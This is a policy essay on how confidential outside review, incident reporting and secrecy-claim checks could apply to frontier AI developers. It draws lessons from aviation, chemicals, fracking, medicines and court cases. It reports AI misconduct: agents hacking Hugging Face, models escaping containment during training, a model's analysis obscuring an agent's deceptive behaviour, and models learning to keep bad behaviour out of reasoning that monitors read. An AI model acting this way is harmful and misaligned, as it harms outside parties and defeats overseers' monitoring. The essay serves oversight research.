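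The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which understood aviation but had no power to punish anyone, took over handling the reports in 1976. NASA still runs the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

When a pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong, safety analysts read it and may phone the person with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the person's name. It removes or generalises other identifying details, such as exact dates and the airline's name, before adding the account to a public database. The FAA sees the anonymised version, but NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

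The FAA also offers limited immunity. If it discovers a violation by other means, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, the violation was accidental, and it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no recorded violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, and that finding stays on the pilot's record.

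NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about two million since 1976. When a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA, the manufacturer or whoever else can fix it. These alerts have led to corrections to charts, runway signs and equipment. It is much harder to show how many accidents the system has prevented. Reporting is voluntary and NASA doesn't verify every account, so a rise in reports about one problem may mean only that more pilots chose to report it.

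Good reports can also fail to prompt change in time. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, several pilots reported problems with the aircraft to ASRS, and one called its flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The US grounded the aircraft only after a second crash in March 2019. Journalists then found the complaints in the public database, which they couldn't have done if NASA had published only annual totals.

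### Could AI have a similar channel?

The state AI laws lack most of the conditions that make NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) work. Pilots can report a near miss, but developers generally have to report only after serious harm or a narrow kind of deception. NASA publishes detailed accounts without names, while California will publish aggregated information, which may omit the sequence of events others could learn from. The AI laws also rely mainly on reports from companies, whereas ASRS collects reports from the individuals who saw what happened.

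None of the state laws rewards a developer for reporting. A prompt and honest report might even help the Attorney General prove that the developer broke its own safety framework. The European Commission says reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but this assurance is much weaker than immunity. The agencies that receive reports are also not fully separate from those that enforce the law. California's Office of Emergency Services can't sue a developer, but it may pass the report to agencies that can. In Illinois, the Attorney General, who enforces the law, receives the report at the same time as the emergency agency.

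Immunity would need limits, because an AI company has far more money than a pilot and far more control over its systems than a pilot has over an airline. An AI version could exclude deliberate violations and accidents, as the FAA does. The September escape would suit a protected channel, since it was apparently unintended and did no known harm. The Hugging Face attack harmed another company and would belong in a mandatory report, just as an air crash goes to accident investigators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that proposals for AI incident reporting have different and even conflicting goals. With two channels, at least no single report would have to serve both learning and punishment.

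Anonymity would be the hardest part of aviation reporting to copy. A report about a missed runway light could come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. As of July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED. If an anonymous report said that a search agent escaped during training and that the company then paused all its most advanced work, most people in the field could name the company. Individuals would be exposed too, because perhaps six people on one team would have known about the gap in the filter.

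Removing more detail would protect them, but other developers need to know the kind of gap to check their own systems. The operator could wait several months before publishing, or combine cases from several years and from smaller AI companies. It could also give the technical details only to the developers' security teams and publish a general account. This would be easier than in aviation, because the operator could reach every large developer with a few phone calls. But those teams work for competitors, so the operator would have to remove any trade secrets that weren't needed to fix the problem.

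## Outside evaluators with confidential access

Under a confidentiality agreement, a small team of outside evaluators can read material that an AI company won't publish, then publish its judgement without the evidence. NASA plays a similar role in aviation, where it can read a pilot's full account of a mistake because it neither punishes pilots nor competes with airlines.

How much that opinion is worth depends on the evaluator's contract with the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies usually negotiate these contracts case by case, seldom reveal the terms, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, describes its terms in its reviews, so readers can see what some companies have agreed to.

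### The terms of the bargain

An evaluator may be able to query only the finished model, as a customer would, or may also have access to the company's unredacted report, raw records and staff. An evaluator with more access relies less on what the company chooses to say. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation of a misbehaving model requires running the model, reading complete transcripts of its work and interviewing staff. This could take weeks or months.

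An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it, a problem the Illinois audit will also face. METR's standard policy is not to take payment for such assessments. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a developer's fee to survive, though it still needs the developer's invitation.

The company normally reads the evaluator's text before publication, which is fair because the evaluator might reveal a secret by accident. But a company with broad power to delete secrets might also delete criticism, and one with a veto can suppress the whole review. The evaluator therefore needs the right to tell readers that the company removed something and whether it was important. The company can grant this right without giving up any trade secret.

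Companies also have to trust the evaluator, because any outsider who holds their secrets could leak them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a closed group within METR may see. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

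### METR's first review of an Anthropic report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work in ways that later led to catastrophe. Over about ten weeks, a small METR team read redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an unredacted internal critique, and samples of test data. It also questioned Anthropic in writing and on calls.

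METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions were reasonable given the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions concerned Anthropic's data filtering and training methods, the changes from one model to the next, and the progress of its research projects. METR found them justified. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked all of them, which readers of only the public version could not have known.

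The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned the growth in computing power behind Opus 4, adjusted for better algorithms, and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, but the final report disclosed only that METR had received it. METR considered this appropriate. METR relied on the redacted information when it agreed that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. Readers have to take METR's word on that point, and partly Anthropic's, because METR could not directly verify the computing estimates.

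METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that the company knew of no unusual reason why its test results might mislead. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. To check the answers, METR arranged to interview employees who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. The blog post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* treats this as a good way to ease fears that developers lie about their safety testing. The method is promising, but a single interview can't rule out much.

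METR's follow-up questions had a clearer effect. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave bad behaviour out of its reasoning, where monitors look for it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes.

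### Five redactions and a staff survey

In early 2026 METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR would also have labelled the public-safety passage as operational security.

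The first of these points could decide whether a redaction is lawful under SB 53, which doesn't accept commercial sensitivity alone as a ground. Only someone with the full text could have noticed the difference.

METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not strongly influence METR's conclusions.

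METR learned more from private correspondence with Anthropic, in which it asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points. Some of the answers resolved its concerns. Anthropic also revealed that one of its tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than the company reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to carry out sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR didn't judge whether facts like these belonged in the public report, so its approval of the five redactions covers only text that Anthropic wrote and then removed.

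That gap was larger in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions in this section, but the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence. The main item was a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

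Five employees had originally given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card, but the private material showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. The survey's lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought there was a 45 percent chance that the model could do the job would have counted towards the reassuring result.

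METR still agreed the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without signs of such automation. It published this criticism with an updated review, which assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. It vetoed neither, though METR reworded one minor criticism of the sabotage report to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. METR was free to tell people that the reviews were under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions. METR (2026) also published its review of an earlier draft of the sabotage report, so readers can see which criticisms disappeared after Anthropic revised it.

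### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. This access was unusually direct, because reviewers of a risk report mostly read the company's own account.

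The time and scope were much more limited. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. They had seven questions to answer and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, so their report is not an endorsement of it.

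They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Because they had so little time, they used other OpenAI models to help read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, the model's analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of their scope and terms. Its feedback also led to changes in emphasis and tone. In return, the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

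This statement lets the investigators warn readers without revealing a secret. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it even vaguely, they could not honestly have made the statement, and its absence or a change in its wording would have alerted readers.

In a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. The commenter praised the investigators and blamed the company's terms. Another commenter thought the report was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account.

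| | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated research section | Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **Time** | About ten weeks | About four weeks | About nine weeks | Six days on site |
| **Main secret evidence** | Full report, internal critique, one interview | Full report, internal critique, written answers | Survey questions, internal monitoring results | Over a thousand transcripts |
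| **Company's power over the text** | Review before publication | Redaction and veto | Redaction and veto | Redaction |
| **Verdict on redactions** | Justified | Justified, with doubts about labels | None to assess | None important, except as noted |

Anthropic has since agreed to a longer METR investigation of the incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic says METR will have eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR.

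While assembling transcripts for METR under the agreement, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, before METR had reported anything. Preparing evidence for an outsider can apparently make a company check its own work more carefully.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers need a way to tell a six-day visit from a full audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an assessment can support. Some of its many authors work for METR or other organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the practical difficulties but also stand to gain if the field grows.

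| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Largely information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | Peak of current practice; proposed baseline |
| **AAL-2** | More non-public information and fewer company statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
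| **AAL-3** | Fewer assumptions and wider access than AAL-2 | Greater confidence across systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Enough access to detect serious deception | Ruling out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's reviews of Anthropic seem closest to AAL-1. METR saw a lot of private material, but Anthropic selected or summarised much of it, and METR could not verify some important claims. The OpenAI investigators had better raw evidence but covered only part of one incident. Anthropic's new agreement with METR has some features of AAL-2, especially the freedom to speak to staff, but it also covers particular incidents rather than the whole company.

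The Illinois auditor and experts appointed by the European Commission have legal rights of access, which could support a higher assurance level than access by invitation has so far. Whether they reach AAL-2 will depend on how they use those rights, since an auditor entitled to see everything can still end up reading only what the company recommends.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a company could protect its most sensitive files by showing them to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises, or by having an AI system analyse them and pass on a summary. The OpenAI investigation shows a weakness in the AI option. If the system describes another model's behaviour too favourably, an auditor who can't open the original file may never find out.

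Assessments also go out of date quickly. By the time METR published its review of the automated research section in May 2026, Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the audit lapse when those conditions change.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

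Governments can test models using knowledge that private evaluators lack, including secret information about weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built their testing through voluntary cooperation with developers. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

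The British institute said early in 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game its tests. It planned to publish selected results, leaving out proprietary information and anything sensitive for national security. That May, it published results for five models but identified them only by colours. The results showed what leading models could do, but a hospital choosing between two of them could not tell which had done worse.

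The two governments were more open when they worked together. In late 2024 they published joint reports that named the models they had tested, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and gave results. These reports show that a government can test a model under an agreement with its developer and still publish specific findings.

The US Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025 and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. That September, CAISI published a detailed and highly critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation. A critical report on an unreleased American model is harder to publish, because the developer might be less willing to share its next model.

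A government's findings can also reach the public through the developer. Anthropic has acknowledged that the UK institute reported an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left the incident out of its assessment of the other four incidents and plans to analyse it separately. Readers therefore learn from Anthropic that an incident occurred, but not what it was.

### When the government keeps the secret

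*Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, July 2026) reported that the US government had started to influence how developers release frontier models, and that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the government's lack of transparency. Whitford expected the concerns to persist because civilian and intelligence agencies did not appear to be coordinating their work. In this case companies, which usually defend secrecy in disputes about AI safety, were among those asking for more information.

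State secrecy can keep test results even from the company that built the model. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests of the model's nuclear knowledge with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons. To protect sensitive information, the agency gave Anthropic only high-level measures and guidance, and Anthropic didn't publish the results. Removing every trade-secret exemption would not have made the detailed results public, because Anthropic never had them.

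METR can press a company to publish a trade secret, but it can't press one to publish a classified result. An evaluator with a security clearance might not even be allowed to say that an unpublished result contradicts the developer's public account.

The developer's virus test shows how this could mislead people. The company reports truthfully that its model scored below the threshold of 70. Government scientists then run a harder test, based on secret knowledge of how real weapons programmes failed, and find that the model gives serious help. They privately ask the company to strengthen its safeguards. If the government's test and its result are classified, the only published evidence is the company's reassuring score.

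The scientists have good reason to hide their questions, because an attacker might learn from them which steps matter most. They could still publish less sensitive facts, such as which broad dangers they tested for, whether they asked for changes and whether the company made them. They could also say whether they agree with the company's published conclusion, which would serve the same purpose for classified evidence as the redaction statement did for OpenAI's secrets.

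### Does confidential review only move the trust elsewhere?

When an outside evaluator judges confidential evidence, the public has to trust the evaluator. This is a serious objection because readers can't repeat the analysis and may be unable to tell a mistaken or timid evaluator from a good one. If the evaluator relies on company figures it can't verify, as METR did with Anthropic's computing estimates, readers have to trust the company as well.

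METR's record gives some reason to trust it. It has published disagreements with Anthropic and found a miscounted survey answer, and its questions led the company to correct a claim about training. An evaluator meant only to reassure people would have little reason to publish such things. METR also identifies which of its conclusions rely on private evidence, so readers can give them less weight than those based on public tests.

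However, companies agreed to all the reviews in this record. A developer that expects a very critical review can decline to invite anyone, and an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model. METR's refusal of fees doesn't solve this problem, because evaluators also need access to the models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request a review of the August 2026 report, and thezvi thought it should at least do so next time.

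*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. It also suggests giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with both the full report and the public version could check whether the company had used redactions to make the auditor's conclusions look more favorable.

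The commenter who criticised OpenAI's terms wanted companies to grant the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, or the law to require investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. With a legal right of access, an evaluator would not depend on the company inviting it back. The public would still not see the evidence, but the company could no longer prevent a review by refusing to take part.

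## Who checks a claim of secrecy: chemicals, fracking, medicines and courts

An outside evaluator can tell readers whether a redaction was justified, but usually can't make the company restore the text. Some regulators can, and their records show how often they accept the secrecy claims they check. In the first year of its publication policy, the European Medicines Agency accepted only about a quarter of the redactions that drug companies proposed. The US Environmental Protection Agency has rejected at least some claims in about 40% of the chemical cases it has decided, but it has a long backlog. Officials check few secrecy claims in fracking, and companies withhold at least one ingredient for most wells.

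### Why unchecked claims grow

Companies have reason to redact too much, since they usually lose nothing by it and disclosure may help a competitor or embarrass them. A court can reject an unjustified secrecy claim only if somebody sues, and an outsider would have to pay lawyers to fight for a passage that may be of little interest. Margoni and King add that the two sides in such lawsuits are usually unequal, so dominant companies can use secrecy claims strategically.

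Officials often have reasons not to challenge a secrecy claim. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) describes those reasons under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals. A company could often claim secrecy by ticking a box. It paid no fee and faced no penalty if the claim was false, but an official who wrongly released the information could face criminal charges. To reject a claim, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to ask the company for its reasons, review them, seek its consent to publication, and persuade the agency's lawyers to issue a denial. It then had to wait 30 days in case the company went to court.

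Requiring companies to justify their secrecy claims can correct some of this imbalance, because an authority can compare a company's reasons with the hidden text. The state AI laws don't require this justification.

### Chemicals before the 2016 reform

TSCA requires companies to notify EPA before they manufacture a new chemical. In 1992 a research firm working for EPA used the agency's internal records to study the secrecy claims companies made between 1979 and 1990. Denison, who summarised the study, worked for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which campaigns for more disclosure.

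Until 1982, EPA required companies to substantiate confidentiality claims about new chemicals at the time they made the claims. In the programme's first four years, companies claimed the chemical's identity as confidential in about 70 percent of notices. After EPA dropped the requirement, the share rose, reaching 92 percent in 1990. This suggests that the requirement had discouraged some claims, but companies were also learning how the system worked. Companies also file reports to warn EPA of substantial risks, and the share of these with secrecy claims rose from 15–18 percent in 1983–85 to 48 percent in 1990. The 1982 change doesn't obviously explain that increase.

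In 1990 EPA challenged all the secrecy claims in a batch of health and safety submissions, and the companies withdrew or narrowed every one. One company had hidden both its own name and the chemical's for reasons of public relations rather than trade secrecy. It explained that the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern".

These claims were unusually weak because TSCA already denied protection to health and safety studies, so the result doesn't mean that every secrecy claim was too broad. The same caution applies to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. An EPA official told the auditors that the agency challenged about 14 claims a year and that companies withdrew nearly all of them, but EPA chose claims that it already suspected were inappropriate. About 95 percent of new-chemical notices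 contained a secrecy claim, and EPA said it lacked the resources to challenge many of these claims.

The 1992 study also compared TSCA with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of pollution from industrial sites. In 1988 companies made only 23 trade-secret claims in more than 70,000 forms. They had to substantiate each claim immediately and have a senior official certify it, and they risked penalties if it was false. These rules probably helped keep the number of claims low, but companies could also claim secrecy for only a few kinds of information, and a report on pollution may contain fewer secrets than a plan for a new product.

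### Chemicals after the reform

Congress amended TSCA in June 2016, and companies must now certify their secrecy claims and substantiate most of them. EPA asks them, for example, to explain specifically how disclosure would harm their competitive position. The agency must rule within 90 days on claims about the identity of chemicals that companies have put on the market, and on at least a quarter of the other claims that aren't exempt from review.

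The reform started slowly. Schwarz and Denison (2018) requested EPA's public files on about 70 new chemicals and found, twenty months after the reform, that companies had often failed to substantiate their claims adequately and that EPA had apparently not reviewed them. Denison reports in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency* that EPA took three and a half years to publish its first decisions. EDF counted 667 decisions, of which 91.3 percent approved the claim in full and 6.4 percent in part. EPA gave the same boilerplate reason for 608 of the approvals.

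EPA's record now looks much stricter. Its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers 10,693 cases decided by April 2025. EPA approved every claim it reviewed in 61 percent of those cases, denied every claim in 28 percent, and split its decision in 11 percent. Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases.

Some of the denials may reflect poor paperwork rather than information that was never secret. The early and later figures also aren't fully comparable, because in 2021 EPA began to count most submissions about several chemicals as several cases. The figures don't show whether companies now make fewer claims, since they include only cases in which a company made one. The 2016 law may not be the only reason for the stricter record. According to EPA's *TSCA Confidential Business Information*, the agency had announced in 2010 that it would generally refuse to hide the identity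 of chemicals in health and safety studies, and had begun to review more than 16,000 secret identities.

Delay is the clearest weakness. If EPA's totals are right, about 7,500 cases were still waiting in April 2025, though the agency's entry for pending cases, 17,364, is too large to fit its total. EPA also took two extra years, until February 2026, to review older claims about chemical identities. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency is falling further behind its legal deadlines and may lose some of its funding.

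The reform also limited most claims to ten years. Boucher (2026) explains in *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* that the first ones were due to expire in June 2026 unless companies renewed them. Expiry saves officials work because a company has to act to keep its information secret. Industry representatives told GAO in 2005 that they could accept renewing claims after five years or more, since some information no longer needs protection by then.

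### Fracking

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas. Many states require them to list the ingredients for each job on FracFocus, an industry-supported website, but most let them withhold an ingredient as a trade secret with little or no review.

*Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of forms with at least one ingredient that companies had labelled "proprietary", "trade secret" or something similar rose from 79.3 percent in 2014 to 87.5 percent in 2022. This measure counts a form that hides one ingredient the same as a form that hides ten. An earlier EPA analysis, reported by Hart Energy, found that companies had withheld at least one ingredient at 70 percent of wells, but only 11 percent of all ingredients.

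The increase doesn't prove that companies were making more false claims. They may have had more real secrets, such as new coatings for the sand that holds cracks in the rock open. The companies that fill in the forms may also not know what is in a supplier's product.

A change to the FracFocus form gives better evidence of overclaiming. Companies had worried that competitors could work out a product's recipe from its list of chemicals. In 2016 FracFocus adopted a default format that lists all the chemicals at a well without linking them to particular products. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) compared the old and new formats using 108,137 forms.

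From July to September 2016, companies withheld an ingredient on 76 percent of the new forms and 93 percent of the traditional ones, but by the last quarter of 2018 the figures were 88 and 85 percent. Withholding may have been less common on the new forms at first because the companies that switched early were more willing to disclose. The new format made it harder to copy a product, but companies could still withhold ingredients, and most continued to do so.

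California went further and prohibited companies from withholding the identity of their chemicals. Underhill and colleagues found withheld ingredients on only eight of the state's 2,253 forms, compared with 86.2 percent of forms in Texas. The eight exceptions were offshore jobs or jobs that had started in late 2013, before the law applied. Differences between the two states' oil fields could hardly explain a rate so close to zero. This shows that a firm rule can force disclosure, but not how many of the ingredients were valuable secrets that a review might have let companies keep.

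Levine, in *Trade Secrets with Secrets*, warns that AI differs from fracking because disclosing secret information about an AI system doesn't necessarily reveal how it works. A competitor who knows the quantity of every ingredient in a fracking fluid has most of the recipe, but knowing a model's test score doesn't help anyone build the model. A company should therefore find it easier to disclose useful facts about a model than about a fracking fluid.

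### Medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates new medicines for the EU. In October 2016 it started publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when they seek approval for a medicine, which describe how they ran their trials and what they found. A company can propose to redact commercially confidential information, but it must justify each redaction, and EMA decides whether to accept it.

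In the first year, EMA published data on 50 medicines and accepted 24 percent of the proposed commercial redactions. Bristows' *The EMA's clinical data publication policy* reports that the agency accepted redactions in 19 of the 54 applications it published, and these affected only 0.01 percent of the pages. The review therefore left few commercial redactions in the reports, although some companies did persuade EMA that they had real secrets.

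Later figures for Covid-19 medicines are similar. Companies proposed commercial redactions in only seven of 46 applications, and EMA accepted some of those redactions in three of the seven. It rejected redactions when the information was already public or the justification was inadequate, and it advised companies not to black out whole paragraphs or pages.

These numbers come from EMA's own records, not an experiment, and they include no comparison group of similar companies whose redactions went unreviewed. Companies may have proposed doubtful redactions because they expected EMA to refuse many of them. EMA's refusals show that the claims failed its own test, but a court might have accepted some of them. Still, companies that had to defend their redactions to a knowledgeable official lost most of the time.

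Companies can respond by putting less in their reports. A senior official at the drug company Janssen advised others that the safest way to protect confidential information was to leave it out, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*. Drug companies can leave out only so much, because EMA needs enough evidence to approve the medicine. An AI developer that has to publish only a summary could leave out much more.

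EMA suspended the policy in 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote, and later restarted it in stages. Because of the move, the suspension isn't good evidence that the reviews cost too much. Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's Policy on the Proactive Publication of Clinical Data* explains that EMA now has 120 days after its scientific committee's opinion to publish the reports. Previously it had 60 days after the European Commission's decision, which comes later than the opinion.

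| | Chemicals | Fracking | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks the claim?** | EPA, with required reviews since 2016 | Usually nobody | EMA, before publication |
| **Main result** | EPA denied all or some claims in 39% of decided cases | Companies withheld an ingredient on 87.5% of forms in 2022 | EMA accepted 24% of proposed redactions in the first year |
| **What else could explain it?** | Poor paperwork; changes in how EPA counts cases | New products with real secrets | Companies asking for more than they expected to get |
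| **Main weakness of the system** | Backlog | No review | Companies may write less |

### How courts handle a disputed secret

The EU's Court of Justice set out a procedure for disputed secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the credit-scoring case that Margoni and King rely on. A phone company had refused a customer a contract because of a poor automated assessment, and the customer asked for an explanation.

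The credit-scoring company must give the information it claims as secret to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Until then, the company can withhold the information from the customer, who doesn't have to prove the claim invalid without having read it. The court also held that national law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

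In Margoni and King's proposed version for AI, the developer would have to substantiate its claim, and the authority would record its reasons and allow as much disclosure as possible. They point out that courts in several EU countries have rejected vague claims, such as one that treated "all company information" as secret. However, a researcher who wants to read a redacted safety test has no legal right like the credit customer's, so a legislature would have to create one or require an authority to start the review on its own initiative.

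American courts can use a protective order, which lets one side's lawyers and experts read the other side's secrets but not share or reuse them. It works much like the EU's confidentiality ring. A judge can therefore accept that software is a trade secret and still let an expert examine it.

But judges often refuse access altogether. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) identify 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. The court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one California case, the judges thought published descriptions of the program's method were enough. A defendant may need to see the code to show why seeing it is necessary, a kind of problem that Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22".

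In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code. The court noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as proof that the program worked. Earlier access to the code of a similar program, FST, also helped the defence. A federal court had ordered the authorities to hand over that code in 2016, and an expert who read it found an undocumented feature that could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

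The TrueAllele cases concern one program, mostly in criminal trials, so we can't use them to predict how often a court would open an AI developer's safety records. They do show that a protective order is useful only if the judge first agrees that the other side needs the material. Cen and colleagues suggest that courts consider substitutes for handing over a model's weights, such as letting an expert query the model and read its logs. A biologist could then rerun a disputed safety test without being able to copy the model.

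### Hattingh's public-interest limit and review

The public-interest limit that Hattingh proposes would stop developers from using trade secrecy to hide what the public needs to know about catastrophic risks. Hattingh would enforce it by letting the state challenge a redaction, in four steps:

1. The developer sends the Attorney General its proposed redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The Attorney General checks them against the legal standard.
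3. If the Attorney General disputes a trade-secret claim, the developer can respond and suggest another way to disclose the information.
4. The developer publishes the updated document.

The Attorney General might accept that competitors could copy the virus test's method, which the developer redacted as a trade secret, but find that the public can't judge the result without knowing something about the method. The developer could then offer to publish the topics it tested, the question writers' qualifications, and how it compared the model with a human expert. With that information, biologists could spot an obvious gap in the test without being able to reproduce it.

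The score is a harder case because the developer redacted it on public safety grounds. Hattingh's third step mentions only trade-secret claims. A legislature should extend it to security claims, so developers can't avoid a challenge by relabelling a redaction.

Other laws already limit secrecy in similar ways. Hattingh cites a Pennsylvania rule on storage tanks that can require a company to disclose health and safety information even if it is a trade secret. The EU's food-safety agency, EFSA, grants confidentiality only when a company requests and justifies it, and can still publish the information to protect public health, according to its *Guidance on the assessment criteria for applications*. The US Constitution may also limit a state's power to force an AI company to publish a valuable secret.

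TSCA's history supports Hattingh's view that a limit on secrecy needs a review to enforce it. The law expressly excluded health and safety studies from protection, yet companies claimed secrecy for more than 20 percent of those they submitted, and EPA let most of the claims stand.

### Would independent stewards work better?

In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller and Aplin (2026) argue against adding public-interest exceptions to trade-secret law. They expect such exceptions to be uncertain and too broad, and to work poorly in practice. They would rather give third parties a role in AI transparency, including as stewards of the public interest.

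Their concern about uncertainty applies to Hattingh's rule. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the public needs to know how a developer got its model to perform well on a test. An official could also apply the rule too broadly and insist on publishing a valuable technique when a short description would do. A steward with access to the full document could make finer distinctions and revise them as the science changed.

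Chemical regulation offers a small example of how trusted outsiders can use confidential data without publishing it. With the cooperation of EPA and chemical companies, Illinois regulators studied information that companies had submitted under TSCA. GAO reports that the information helped the regulators identify highly toxic substances to include in emergency plans, as well as possible violations of state rules.

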